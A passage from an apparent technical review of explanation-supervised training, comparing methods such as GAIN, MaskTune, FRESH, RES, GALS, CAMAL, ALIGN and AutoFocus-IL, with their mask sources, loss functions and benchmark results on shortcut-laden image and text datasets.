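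Their experiments also show how much the value used to replace removed pixels affects tests of saliency maps. MNIST backgrounds are black, so blacking out pixels is a natural way to remove part of a digit. When they blacked out the most salient pixels in an ordinary network's inputs, accuracy fell along a different curve than when they replaced those pixels with the average grey. Retraining the network on the grey-filled images, a common remedy, did not reproduce the curve for black pixels either, because the retrained network could rely on other pixels instead.

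### Hiding what the network uses

The Guided Attention Inference Network (GAIN), from Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, does the reverse. It hides the salient region and requires that the rest of the image no longer suggest the class. The network first computes a Grad-CAM map $A^c$ for a class $c$ that is present in the image. A sigmoid function turns the map into a soft mask, which removes the salient part:

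$$T(A^c) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-s\,(A^c - t)\big)}, \qquad x^{*} = x - T(A^c) \odot x$$

With a threshold $t$ of 0.5 and a steepness $s$ of 10, the mask removes 95% of a cell with a saliency of 0.8 and 5% of one with a saliency of 0.2. The altered image goes through the same network, and the loss adds the network's score for the class:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_c f_c(x^{*})$$

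where $n$ is the number of classes present. If the map covers only a cat's face, the network can still recognise the cat by its body, so the second term is high. Training lowers it by extending the map to the body. This amounts to training for comprehensiveness, whereas saliency-guided training aims for sufficiency. The second term alone would be lowest for a map that covers the whole picture, and Li and colleagues rely on the prediction loss to prevent that.

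They mainly wanted to find complete outlines of objects from image labels, but they also tested the method on a shortcut. In PASCAL VOC, boats nearly always appear on water, and an ordinary network focused on the water. They collected 50 pictures of boats without water and 50 of water without boats. They also trained versions with the squared difference between the saliency map and human outlines added to the training loss, using outlines for 200, 400 or 1,464 training images across all classes, of which 9, 23 and 78 showed boats. The table gives accuracy in percent.

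| Training | Ordinary test images | Boats without water | Water without boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 42 | 30 |
| GAIN without human masks | 90 | 48 | 62 |
| … with 9 outlined boat images | 93 | 64 | 68 |
| … with 23 | 93 | 74 | 76 |
| … with 78 | 94 | 84 | 84 |

Without human masks, GAIN made the network much less likely to detect a boat in empty water, but recognition of boats on land improved by only six points, or three pictures. In *Guided Attention Inference Network* (2019), a longer version of the paper, Li and colleagues explain that the method trains the network to use everything that goes with the label, which here means both boat and water. Water alone is then no longer enough, but the network still relies on it because nothing in the training images separates the two. Human outlines provide the missing information, and even a few of them had a large effect. However,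 they act through a loss on the saliency map, so the experiment doesn't show how much hiding parts of the image contributed once the outlines were available.

### Hiding what the network found first

GAIN hides and reveals parts of the image throughout training, but *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) masks each training image once, after the network has finished ordinary training. It computes a saliency map for each image with a variant of Grad-CAM and blacks out every position whose saliency is more than two standard deviations above the image's mean. It then trains the same network on the masked images for one more epoch at a low learning rate. The lower thresholds tested removed too much of the image, and a higher one removed almost nothing. More epochs or a higher learning rate made the network forget what it had learned before.

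MaskTune has a similar aim to "find-another-explanation", but it continues training one network instead of training several. On CelebA, a collection of portraits, the task was to recognise hair colour. Only 0.85% of the training images show blond men, so an ordinary network tends to classify men's hair as dark. MaskTune raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.2% to 78.0% without group labels, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%.

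Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues first removed Waterbirds images that showed several birds and corrected wrong species labels. On the corrected data, accuracy on the worst group rose from 80.8% to 86.4%. The corrections coincided with a much larger difference, between 80.8% and the 60% that earlier work had reported for an ordinary network on the uncorrected data.

MaskTune hides whatever features the network relied on, whether valid or spurious. If a network has correctly learned to recognise horses by their shape, the extra epoch covers the horse and pushes the network to rely on the fence instead. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues accept this because they want the network to use many features, including some that may be spurious, so that it can cope when one is missing. They object to methods that discard the background altogether, because people also use context to recognise objects and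 because shortcuts can lie on the object itself, as in the portraits. On a test with objects pasted onto random backgrounds, MaskTune raised accuracy from 75.6% to 78.6%, but a method built to ignore context reached 81.1%.

They also combine the predictions of the networks from before and after the extra epoch. If one network relies on grass and the other on the cow, their predictions will differ for a dog on a lawn. The system multiplies their probabilities and gives no answer when the product is low. With 5% of images left unanswered, the error rate on CIFAR-10 was 6.5%, against 7.0% for the best earlier method. None of this helps with a shortcut that has no location, such as a slight tint that a particular camera adds to every pixel.

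### Classifiers that see only the selection

Networks trained with MaskTune or VisFIS still receive complete images after training, so they can return to the shortcut. Select-then-predict models for text restrict the input both during training and in use. One model selects part of the text and a second classifies the text using only that part, whereas attention weights cannot guarantee that the rest of the text is ignored.

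DeYoung and colleagues describe a pipeline for datasets with human rationales. The first model learns to find the passages that people marked, and an independent second model learns to classify from such passages. Without human rationales, Lei and colleagues trained the two models together. Selecting a word is a yes-or-no decision, which has no useful gradient, so they sampled selections at random and used reinforcement learning. Additional penalties keep the selection short and in one piece. In the version that Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, use for comparison, the penalty is

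$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \max\Big(0,\, \frac{|z|}{L} - d\Big) + \lambda_2 \sum_t \frac{|z_t - z_{t-1}|}{L-1}$$

where $z_t$ is 1 if the model selects word $t$, $L$ is the length of the text and $d$ the share of words it may select freely. In a ten-word text, four neighbouring words in the middle give a second sum of 2/9, while four scattered words can give 8/9. This kind of training is unstable, and results depend heavily on the settings.

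Jain and colleagues avoid the problem with a method called FRESH, which trains the parts separately:

1. A first BERT model learns to classify complete texts.
2. An explainer scores each word by its attention weight or input gradient in that model. The procedure keeps either the highest-scoring words or the best continuous passage, for example 30% of a film review or 10% of a medical abstract.
3. A second BERT model learns to classify from these extracts alone, and sees only extracts when people use it.

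The scores in the second step need not be faithful to the first model. Jain and colleagues call the final classifier's explanations faithful by construction because the classifier receives only the text that those scores select. FRESH also predicted better than the jointly trained models. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), a FRESH classifier for Yelp reviews slightly outperformed a model given the full text (97.1 against 96.9), though results depended on which explainer chose the words.

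This guarantee covers only the second model. The selector reads the whole input, so its choice of what to keep can reveal the label. If it kept only a comma from every positive review and only a full stop from every negative one, the classifier could be right every time, and the extract would be a faithful but useless explanation. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training allows selectors to encode predictions in this way. Their test, EVAL-X, evaluates the selection with a separate predictor that estimates the true label probabilities for any subset of the input. This predictor has never learned the selector's code, so it can infer almost nothing from a comma.

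FRESH removes the incentive to develop a code, because the selector gets no reward for helping the classifier. A weaker leak is still possible, because the importance scores come from a model that has read the whole text and formed a prediction. The kinds of words that score highly may therefore differ between classes, and the second model could learn the difference.

A hard selection can also discard context needed for the correct answer. If the selector keeps only "bad" from "not a bad film at all", the classifier cannot recover the meaning. The best system in Carton and colleagues' experiments avoided this by tagging the selected words and leaving the rest visible, but this no longer guarantees that the prediction depends only on the selected words. Selection also does not remove a shortcut that lies inside the extract. If reviews of one director's films are nearly always positive, FRESH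 may select the director's name and classify by it, although a reader could see this from the extract.

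## Where the masks come from and what happens when they are wrong

Errors in the masks affect what the network learns. Drawing thousands of masks by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly take them from other models, which make different errors than people do. The table compares the main sources.

| Source | Cost | Precision | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline by a person, sometimes a specialist | Tracing every image | Follows the object, with loose borders | Leaves out relevant regions |
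| Box | Less work than an outline | A rectangle | Includes background |
| Eye gaze | Eye-tracking equipment and a careful set-up | One point at a time | Misses what people notice without looking straight at it |
| Map from CLIP, a model of images and captions | A few phrases for the whole dataset | A coarse grid, such as 7 by 7 cells | Covers fragments of the object, or something else |
| General segmentation model | Computing time, plus any checking | Sharp borders | Outlines the wrong thing |
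| Mask learned during training | Class labels and extra computation | Soft, fitted to the task | Repeats the classifier's mistakes |

Loose bounding boxes do little harm if the loss doesn't push saliency to fill them, as Rao and colleagues found with enlarged boxes, but other mask errors need different remedies.

### Tolerating human errors

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *RES*, list three problems with hand-drawn outlines. First, the borders are inexact. Second, people stop once they have marked enough to justify the answer. Someone explaining why a photograph shows wild nature may circle some of the wildflowers and skip another, and a loss that penalises all saliency outside the outline then penalises the network for using the skipped flower. Third, the marks are binary, while saliency is graded.

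RES uses two masks for each image, $F$ for parts that should matter and $C$ for parts that should not. Let $H = F - C$, so that a cell has the value 1, −1 or, if nobody marked it, 0. The loss is

$$\max\Big(0,\; \big\lVert (\hat S - H)\odot \mathbf 1_{H \neq 0}\big\rVert - \epsilon\Big) \;+\; d\big(S \odot \mathbf 1_{H\neq 0},\; h(F,C)\odot \mathbf 1_{H\neq 0}\big)$$

Here $\hat S$ is 1 where the saliency $S$ reaches a threshold and −1 elsewhere, $\epsilon$ is the slack, $h$ smooths the masks and $d$ is a distance. The factor $\mathbf 1_{H\neq 0}$ removes every unmarked cell from the loss.

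Suppose four cells have saliency scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. The annotator marked the first two as relevant and the third as irrelevant, and overlooked the fourth. A plain L1 loss that treats the overlooked cell as irrelevant adds up to $0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.6$, half of it from that cell. In RES, any threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 sorts the three marked cells correctly, so the first term of the loss is zero, and the fourth cell doesn't count. RES searches for the threshold that sorts the most marked cells correctly, then uses a smooth approximation of the step function so that gradients can pass through it.

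Subtracting the slack doesn't change the gradient while the mismatch is larger than $\epsilon$. Below that, the gradient is zero, so the network need not reproduce the annotator's last few errors. The smoothing deals with borders. For example, a filter with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 turns the mask 0, 1, 1, 0 into the target 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, so a cell just outside the border may have some saliency. RES-G uses a fixed Gaussian filter, while RES-L learns the filter along with the network. Since training adjusts the RES-L filter to lower the same loss, the target can move toward the network's saliency map as well as the map toward the target.

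Gao and colleagues tested RES on two tasks with only 100 training images per task, and compared it with GRADIA's L1 loss and with HAICS, which uses cross-entropy. The table gives means of five runs, in percent.

| Training | Men or women: accuracy | Men or women: IoU | Nature or city: accuracy | Nature or city: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.4 | 13.7 | 93.4 | 38.6 |
| GRADIA | 70.0 | 16.7 | 95.0 | 39.6 |
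| HAICS | 69.3 | 17.6 | 94.9 | 41.3 |
| RES-G | 71.3 | 23.0 | 95.9 | 46.0 |
| RES-L | 70.4 | 23.6 | 95.5 | 44.6 |

Compared with GRADIA, RES clearly improved the maps and improved the predictions by about a point. The fixed smoothing filter gave better accuracy than the learned one on both tasks. The amount of slack mattered little, as RES-L beat ordinary training on the first task at every setting Gao and colleagues tried, including zero.

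Tolerance helped most when data were scarcest. With 10 or 20 training images, GRADIA and HAICS were less accurate than ordinary training, while RES was still more accurate. A weakness of the IoU figures is that the test outlines come from the same annotation process and presumably contain the same kinds of error. But three people who rated the maps directly on a five-point scale also preferred RES, with average ratings of 4.40 for RES-G and 4.35 for RES-L, against 3.92 for GRADIA and 3.79 for ordinary training.

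### A phrase instead of an outline

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, replaced the outlines with phrases. Their method, GALS, uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. For a dataset of birds, the user writes "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". Grad-CAM then shows which cells of each training image raise its similarity to these phrases. With the resulting map $A$, scaled to between 0 and 1, the classifier trains on

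$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_p \left|(1 - A_p)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

This is close to the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, but it uses a graded mask and absolute values instead of squares. A pixel with $A_p = 0.9$ gets a tenth of the full penalty.

The phrase doesn't have to name the classes, because this method uses CLIP only to find the bird. The classifier learns from the labels to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds, a task on which CLIP often did worse than an ordinary network.

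On Waterbirds, GALS raised worst-group accuracy by 2.9 points over the next-best method when 5% of the training birds appeared on the wrong background, and by 15.2 points when none did. None of the competing methods used masks. When every training bird matched its background, the share of images in which the explanation map's brightest point fell on the bird was also 12.8 points higher than with any other method. This is better evidence than usual because Petryk and colleagues measured it with RISE, an explainer that the loss had not trained.

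They also kept the same training images and labels but changed the phrases to ones like "a photo of a landscape", and tested how well the network recognised the background. Worst-group accuracy on this task rose from 72.9% to 80.2%. A few words can therefore steer a network toward either of two features that fit the labels equally well.

The effects on less artificial data were smaller or mixed. On photographs of five kinds of red meat, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.2%. In predicting whether a caption writer had described someone as a man or a woman, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 74.2% for women and fell from 83.6% to 79.8% for men. This narrowed the gap between the two, which was one of the aims.

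GALS fails when CLIP can't find the thing described, and Petryk and colleagues expect trouble with phrases such as "the person in the blue shirt sitting next to the table". GALS also can't separate features that share the same pixels, such as a person's age and race.

Nautiyal, Arranz Gheorghe and colleagues (2025), in *PARIC*, object that CLIP gives every image and phrase one fixed vector, although many phrases fit the same image. They add small networks that turn each vector into a probability distribution, draw 50 samples, compute a map from each and take the mean or the median. The results differ little from those of GALS. On Waterbirds with no exceptions in training, accuracy was 96.8% with the median and 96.7% with GALS, and on the version with 5% exceptions both reached 96.9%. On the task with men and women, the mean gave 70.2% and GALS 68.9%, but each figure varied by about two points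 between runs. PARIC's results were often steadier than those of GALS, though not on every dataset.

The Waterbirds scores are hard to reconcile with other work. The best box-guided network of Rao and colleagues reached 78.1% on the version without exceptions, and GALS averaged 87.3% over the two classes in Petryk and colleagues' validation on the easier version. Nautiyal and colleagues report accuracy by type of bird but not by combination of bird and background, so their results don't show how well their networks classified birds on the wrong background.

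### Accurate masks and similar accuracy

*CAMAL* makes the opposite choice. Its masks are exact object outlines that come with the dataset, on the grounds that CLIP's maps are too unreliable to learn from. With $S$ as the Grad-CAM map and $M$ as the mask, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\left(\frac{\sum_p S_p(1-M_p)}{\sum_p (1-M_p)} - \frac{\sum_p S_p M_p}{\sum_p M_p}\right)$$

The bracket contains the mean saliency outside the mask minus the mean saliency inside. In the earlier four-pixel image, the mask covers the first three pixels and the fourth is a shortcut. After each map is divided by its maximum, the bracket equals 0.67 for the map that peaks on the shortcut, 0 for the flat map, −0.44 for the map on two pixels of the object and −1 for the map that fills the mask. CAMAL therefore scores the map on two object pixels better than the flat one, which the L1 loss does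 not. But it scores the map that fills the mask best, because its designers believe a reliable decision should use the whole object.

They tested six networks: three convolutional ones (ResNet-18, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet), two transformers (ViT and Swin), and MaxViT, which combines both designs. The three datasets contained breast ultrasound scans, images of 37 cat and dog breeds, and images of 102 kinds of flowers. The table gives the pet results, in percent, with no guidance, with guidance from CLIP's maps, and with guidance from the exact masks.

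| Network | IoU: none | IoU: CLIP | IoU: masks | Accuracy: none | Accuracy: CLIP | Accuracy: masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.8 | 2.5 | 67.1 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 77.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 3.7 | 3.8 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 80.6 |
| EfficientNet | 8.8 | 4.4 | 71.3 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| ViT | 7.9 | 3.2 | 80.2 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| Swin | 8.9 | 5.1 | 73.2 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| MaxViT | 7.5 | 4.8 | 74.0 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 94.1 |

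For ResNet-18, guidance from the exact masks produced 27 times as much overlap as guidance from CLIP's maps, which left the network's map further from the animal than no guidance did. Yet across all 18 combinations of network and dataset, the exact masks gave higher accuracy than CLIP's maps in only nine, with an average advantage of 1.1 points. The advantage averaged 3.1 points for ResNet-18 and 4.2 for ConvNeXt, but the average difference for the other four networks was slightly negative.

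One reason may be that these datasets have no planted shortcut, so a network that uses the sofa as well as the cat is no less accurate on the test images. Better masks could matter much more on Waterbirds, where the background is misleading, but the CAMAL paper does not test this.

Alternatively, part of the benefit may have little to do with location. Networks guided by CLIP were on average about two points more accurate than unguided ones, even though their maps overlapped so little with the objects. A penalty on saliency may simply regularize the network, as weight decay does. Training with each mask moved to a different image would help separate this effect from the effect of location.

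The IoU figures also exaggerate the difference. A spot that lies entirely on the cat but covers only 3% of it has an IoU of 0.03. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the CAMAL paper shows examples in which the CLIP-guided maps highlight the wrong places.

The maps from exact masks were also more faithful. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels step by step, the area under the curve of the network's confidence was 39% smaller with CAMAL than with CLIP guidance, but only 13.6% smaller than with no guidance. Much of the 39% difference therefore comes from CLIP guidance making the maps less faithful than they were with no guidance. This is a strong argument for exact masks if the explanations need to be usable, but with most of the networks, CLIP's maps led to about the same accuracy on familiar data.

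Segmentation models are also reducing the work of making exact masks. SAM 3, which Meta released in 2025, finds and outlines objects from a short prompt, so people can check the masks instead of drawing them.

### Learning the mask along with the classifier

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, argue that a general segmentation model doesn't know which object matters for the task. In one of their examples, SAM, an earlier version of the same model, mostly outlined the surroundings of some dogs. Their method, ALIGN, trains a small convolutional network, the masker, to produce a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1. If $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class, the masker minimises

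$$\Big(1 - \big[f_y(x\odot M) - f_y(x \odot (1-M))\big]\Big)^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert M\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\,\Omega_{\text{smooth}}(M)$$

Suppose the classifier is 90% sure of "dog" when it receives only the masked-in part of a photograph and 30% sure when it receives the rest. The difference is 0.6 and the first term is 0.16. The other two terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier in turn minimises

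$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_3\,\text{BCE}(S, M) + \lambda_4 L_{\text{mix}}$$

where BCE is the cross-entropy between its Grad-CAM map and the mask. The term $L_{\text{mix}}$ blends two images of the same class and asks, among other things, that the blend's saliency map equal the blend of their maps. The classifier first trains alone for 200 steps. For another 100 steps, the procedure updates the masker while the classifier stays fixed, and then the classifier while the masker stays fixed.

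Like saliency-guided training, the procedure has no outside information about what should matter, so it can reinforce a shortcut the classifier learned in its first 200 steps.

Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on VLCS, which combines photographs of five classes from four collections, and on Terra Incognita, which contains animal photographs from four locations. When training and test images came from the same collection or location, ALIGN had the highest accuracy in six of eight cases, by 0.03 to 3.1 points. At one location its accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 76.4% for ordinary training.

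The harder test was to train on one collection and test on another. ALIGN was the most accurate method in 8 of 12 pairs on VLCS, but in only 1 of 12 on Terra Incognita, where the new location changes the background. Its average accuracy there was 31.8%, compared with 31.1% for ordinary training and 33.7% for saliency-guided training, though it had the highest AUC in 6 of those 12 pairs.

Hong and colleagues also replaced the learned masks with SAM's, and with the brightness of each pixel, which contains no information about objects. SAM's masks lowered accuracy in six of eight cases, and the brightness masks beat SAM's in six of eight. These figures mostly contradict the paper's conclusion that both kinds of outside mask improved on training without the explanation loss. The SAM results show that a sharp mask of the wrong thing can be worse than none. They don't count against segmentation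 itself, since a model that accepts prompts could have been prompted to segment the dogs.

### Masks that are too wide or too narrow

Hong and colleagues support ALIGN with four lemmas. They divide each image into object and background and compare three networks: one that uses the whole image, one that uses the whole object alone, and one that uses only part of the object. The first corresponds to a mask that is too wide and the third to one that is too narrow.

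The first lemma is that if only the background changes, the output changes less for the network that ignores the background. This follows almost directly from the assumption that this network's gradient on the background is close to zero. But as with $\tanh(10x)$, the gradient has to be close to zero along the whole path between the two images, not just at the images themselves.

The second lemma concerns squared error. It assumes that labels and outputs lie between −1 and 1, that the object determines the label in the same way in training domain $S$ and test domain $T$, and that the average squared label is the same in both. It then states that the error changes by at most

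$$4\,\big|\mathbb E_T[f(x)] - \mathbb E_S[f(x)]\big|$$

This bound is wrong as stated. Suppose half the labels are 1 and half are −1, and a network predicts all of them correctly in training but outputs 0 for every image in the new domain. Its average output is 0 in both domains, so the bound allows no change in error, yet its squared error rises from 0 to 1. The argument works if one pairs images that show the same object against different backgrounds and replaces the change in average output with the average change in output per pair.

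By the third lemma, if each predicted probability changes by at most $\epsilon$, cross-entropy changes by at most $\epsilon$ divided by the smallest probability the network gives. If that smallest probability is 0.01, a change of 0.05 could raise the loss by as much as 5, so the guarantee is weak for confident networks. Both of these lemmas also limit only the change in error, so a network that gives the same answer to every input satisfies them perfectly.

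The fourth lemma covers narrow masks, which include only part of the object. The best possible predictor that uses the whole object has an error no higher than that of the best one that uses only part of it, and a lower error if the missing part contains further information about the label. The lemma is true, but it applies only to ideal predictors. With 100 training images, a network may well do better with fewer features, as Erion and colleagues found when they predicted survival.

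### A model in place of human gaze

Robots often learn by imitation, which means training a network to map camera images to an expert's actions. Such a network can easily learn to rely on a side effect of the expert's action, such as a brake light on the dashboard, instead of the action's cause. Some researchers have used the expert's gaze to guide the network away from this mistake. But recording gaze takes special equipment, and a gaze point is hard to turn into a mask because drivers also respond to things at the edge of their vision.

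Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, let a vision-language model choose what matters:

1. The model, Qwen2.5-VL, receives 25 frames from a demonstration and writes a summary of the task and a list of objects that might appear.
2. An object detector finds these objects in every frame, and a tracking step links them over time.
3. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model receives the frame, the summary and the expert's action, and picks the objects that matter for that action. A pedestrian on the road should count, for example, but not one on the pavement.
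4. Each chosen object adds a round spot to the saliency map, and spots from the last four frames remain as fainter, wider traces.

For the driving experiments, the map before scaling is

$$\bar g_t(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} 0.7^k \sum_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p - \mu^{(i)}_{t-k}\rVert^2}{2\,(15/0.8^k)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu^{(i)}_{t-k}$ is the centre of object $i$, $k$ frames ago. A current object has a peak of 1 and a spread of 15 pixels. After four frames, these become 0.24 and 37. The object's size plays no role, so a lorry and a traffic light get the same spot.

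Training adds the penalty $\lambda\lVert(1-g_t)\odot\psi^2\rVert_2$, where $g_t$ is the scaled map and $\psi$ is the last convolutional feature map. The penalty directly weakens the features outside the spots, so it needs no explainer or second derivatives.

In the driving simulator CARLA, AutoFocus-IL raised the average driving score of plain imitation from 47.8 to 62.4 on routes from the training data and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new ones. The best methods that used recorded human gaze scored about two points lower on both. The model's choices can therefore match human gaze in this task, but with standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8 for AutoFocus-IL, the difference is too small to show that they are better. Without the memory of past frames, the scores fell to 49.8 and 16.0, only a little above plain imitation. Gong and colleagues suggest that this memory makes up for objects that the detector misses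 in single frames.

They also trained a real robot arm on 100 demonstrations per task, with and without distracting objects in the background. In ten attempts each, the arm lifted a carrot 7 times both without and with distractors, compared with 5 and 1 for plain imitation. It pulled a pot 8 and 6 times, compared with 2 and 0. These samples are small, but the differences with distractors are large. The detector failed to recognise the robot's gripper, so the researchers had to fine-tune a second one for it, and the procedure was not entirely automatic. The procedure can also miss a change in importance when no object appears or disappears, as when a pedestrian already in view steps onto the road.

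### What remains of the human explanation

In GALS, a person still decides what should matter, but only once for the whole dataset. The phrase "a photo of a bird" is a global instruction, like Liu and Avci's list of identity words, and CLIP turns it into a local mask for each image. In AutoFocus-IL, people supply only the demonstrations, and the vision-language model infers both the task and the relevant objects. ALIGN uses only class labels, which ordinary training also uses, so its masks add no human judgement. All three methods can reasonably be called "explanation supervision", but only GALS includes a human instruction that could be right or wrong.

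Masks drawn by people and masks generated by models also tend to have different errors. People who draw outlines tend to misplace borders or miss a region, and RES can tolerate some of these errors. A model trained on web images may share the classifier's shortcut. If most web pictures of boats show water, CLIP may repeatedly highlight the water for "a photo of a boat", and smoothing the mask's border won't fix that. Petryk and colleagues warn that CLIP may also have learned stereotypes from its training data.

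Comparing a model's explanation maps with masks from CLIP measures only how well the maps agree with CLIP, even where CLIP is wrong. Researchers could see that CLIP-guided maps barely overlapped with the cats and dogs only because someone had outlined the animals. A developer who trains with generated masks therefore still needs some test images with masks that people have drawn or checked.

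## How the methods compare in accuracy and in explanations

Most papers on explanation supervision compare a new method with a few older ones, on data and in settings that its inventors chose. Friedrich et al. and Gao et al. ran broader comparisons. Friedrich et al. used large image datasets with a known shortcut, whereas Gao et al.'s image tasks have no planted shortcut and only 100 training images each.

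### Six methods against the same shortcut

Friedrich and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on Decoy MNIST and on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which puts the same grey squares on small pictures of clothing. They also trained VGG16, an older network pretrained on ImageNet, on about 21,000 images from the skin collection with coloured patches. They excluded images with patches from the main test set.

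They scored explanations by measuring how much of the marked shortcut region has saliency above the test-set average. A lower value of this "wrong reason" score is better. They computed it with several explainers, including one abbreviated as "IG", which is the plain input gradient, not integrated gradients. The table gives means of five runs, in percent.

| Training | Digits: accuracy | Clothing: accuracy | Skin: accuracy | Skin: wrong reason, input gradients | Skin: wrong reason, Grad-CAM |
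|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on data without squares | 98.8 | 89.1 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 16.6 | 27.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| Influence penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 17.2 | 28.5 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | 25.5 | 5.4 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | 31.1 | 22.0 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 32.7 | 36.6 |

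On the digits, every method recovers at least 17.7 of the 19.9 accuracy points lost to the squares, so this popular benchmark hardly separates them. The methods differ more on the clothing. There, the input-gradient penalty, the influence penalty and counterexamples come within two points of a network trained without the squares, while the Grad-CAM penalty and CDEP recover only about 60 to 66% of the lost accuracy. These two also lowered accuracy on the training images from 99.5% to about 90%, so they probably suppressed some useful evidence along with the squares.

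HINT, which rewards saliency on the garment, did no better than ordinary training on the clothing dataset. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the reward strategy, but in their own experiments HINT gained 21 points on the same dataset when the masks covered only half of each garment, which makes that explanation doubtful. Their version also replaces the original ranking loss with the squared difference between the Grad-CAM map and the mask, which penalises saliency outside the garment too.

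All these accuracies are somewhat inflated because Friedrich and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the shortcut-free test images.

No method raised accuracy on the skin images, although most improved the maps. The Grad-CAM penalty reduced Grad-CAM saliency on the patches from 35.2 to 0.9 but left accuracy unchanged at 88.4% on the test set without patches. A second test set contains the same cancers, but its benign images have patches. The ordinary network scored 93.0% on this set, 4.6 points more than on the first. The difference was 3.9 points after training with the Grad-CAM penalty and 6.1 points with the input-gradient penalty. Benign lesions with patches may be easier to classify for other reasons, but the simplest explanation is that the networks still used the patches.

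Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure here. Heo and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst-performing group in similar skin images and did find gains.

### Wrong masks, few masks and late repair

Friedrich and colleagues also varied the quality of the masks. An arbitrary mask marks a small rectangle at the edge of the image, away from the digit and the square, and an empty mask marks nothing. Neither should change accuracy much. The table shows the change in accuracy on Decoy MNIST compared with ordinary training, in percentage points.

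| Training | Arbitrary mask | Empty mask | Half of the square | Whole square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | +3.3 | +1.0 | +19.6 | +19.9 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | −4.2 | +1.8 | +9.5 | +18.5 |
| Influence penalty | −22.1 | +1.5 | +17.2 | +20.2 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +3.5 | +17.9 | +18.2 |
| HINT (mask on the digit instead) | +4.1 | −0.4 | +17.7 | +17.7 |
| Counterexamples | +0.3 | +0.2 | +6.7 | +20.0 |

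Most methods do nearly as well with half a mask as with a whole one. Counterexamples are the clearest exception, because each altered copy still contains half of the grey square, which identifies the digit as well as the whole square does. The result for the influence penalty with arbitrary masks averages very different runs (the standard deviation is 39.6 points), and Friedrich and colleagues think training sometimes produced a network that was only guessing.

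On the digits, CDEP gained almost as much from arbitrary masks as from correct ones, so its success there can't be credited to what the masks marked. On the clothing, correct masks helped more than arbitrary ones, with gains of 18.4 and 12.2 points respectively.

The shortcut is so simple that, with 60,000 training images, the input-gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the effect of the squares. Counterexamples needed considerably more masks, but training with them took little more than a third as long as training with the penalty.

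People usually discover a shortcut after training. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained networks normally for 50 epochs, until the networks relied on the squares, and then turned on the correction. Every method except CDEP and the influence penalty restored test accuracy. With the gradient penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before recovering, probably because the new loss term was very large at first.

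### A hundred training images

Gao and colleagues' four image tasks are telling men from women, telling nature from city scenes, detecting glasses on faces and detecting prohibited items in luggage X-rays. The results come from three runs. The methods don't all use the same pretrained network, or backbone, so each is comparable only to the baseline that shares its backbone. Each cell gives accuracy, then IoU.

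| Training (backbone) | Men or women | Nature or city | Glasses | Luggage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ResNet50) | 0.680 / 0.147 | 0.947 / 0.397 | 0.991 / 0.134 | 0.961 / 0.195 |
| GRADIA (ResNet50) | 0.695 / 0.243 | 0.952 / 0.378 | 0.990 / 0.375 | 0.974 / 0.213 |
| RES (ResNet50) | 0.690 / 0.240 | 0.956 / 0.435 | 0.991 / 0.302 | 0.962 / 0.235 |
| Saliency-guided (ResNet50) | 0.645 / 0.044 | 0.937 / 0.056 | 0.996 / 0.292 | 0.962 / 0.062 |
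| Ordinary (VGG16) | 0.637 / 0.058 | 0.953 / 0.191 | 0.996 / 0.299 | 0.917 / 0.147 |
| Gradient penalty (VGG16) | 0.624 / 0.091 | 0.953 / 0.224 | 0.994 / 0.332 | 0.950 / 0.155 |
| CDEP (VGG16) | 0.628 / 0.100 | 0.934 / 0.127 | 0.996 / 0.042 | 0.959 / 0.061 |

GRADIA gains 1.5 points over its own baseline, or about ten of the 700 test photographs, while the gradient penalty loses 1.3 points against its own. GRADIA's score in the first column is seven points higher than the gradient penalty's, but more than half of that difference already exists between the two baselines.

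The methods change the maps much more than the predictions. GRADIA and RES raise IoU by more than half on the first task and more than double it for glasses, where accuracy was already 99% and had little room to rise. Saliency-guided training, which uses no human masks, lowers both accuracy and IoU on the first two tasks. Accuracy can also improve while the maps get worse. For luggage, CDEP raises accuracy by 4.2 points but lowers IoU by more than half.

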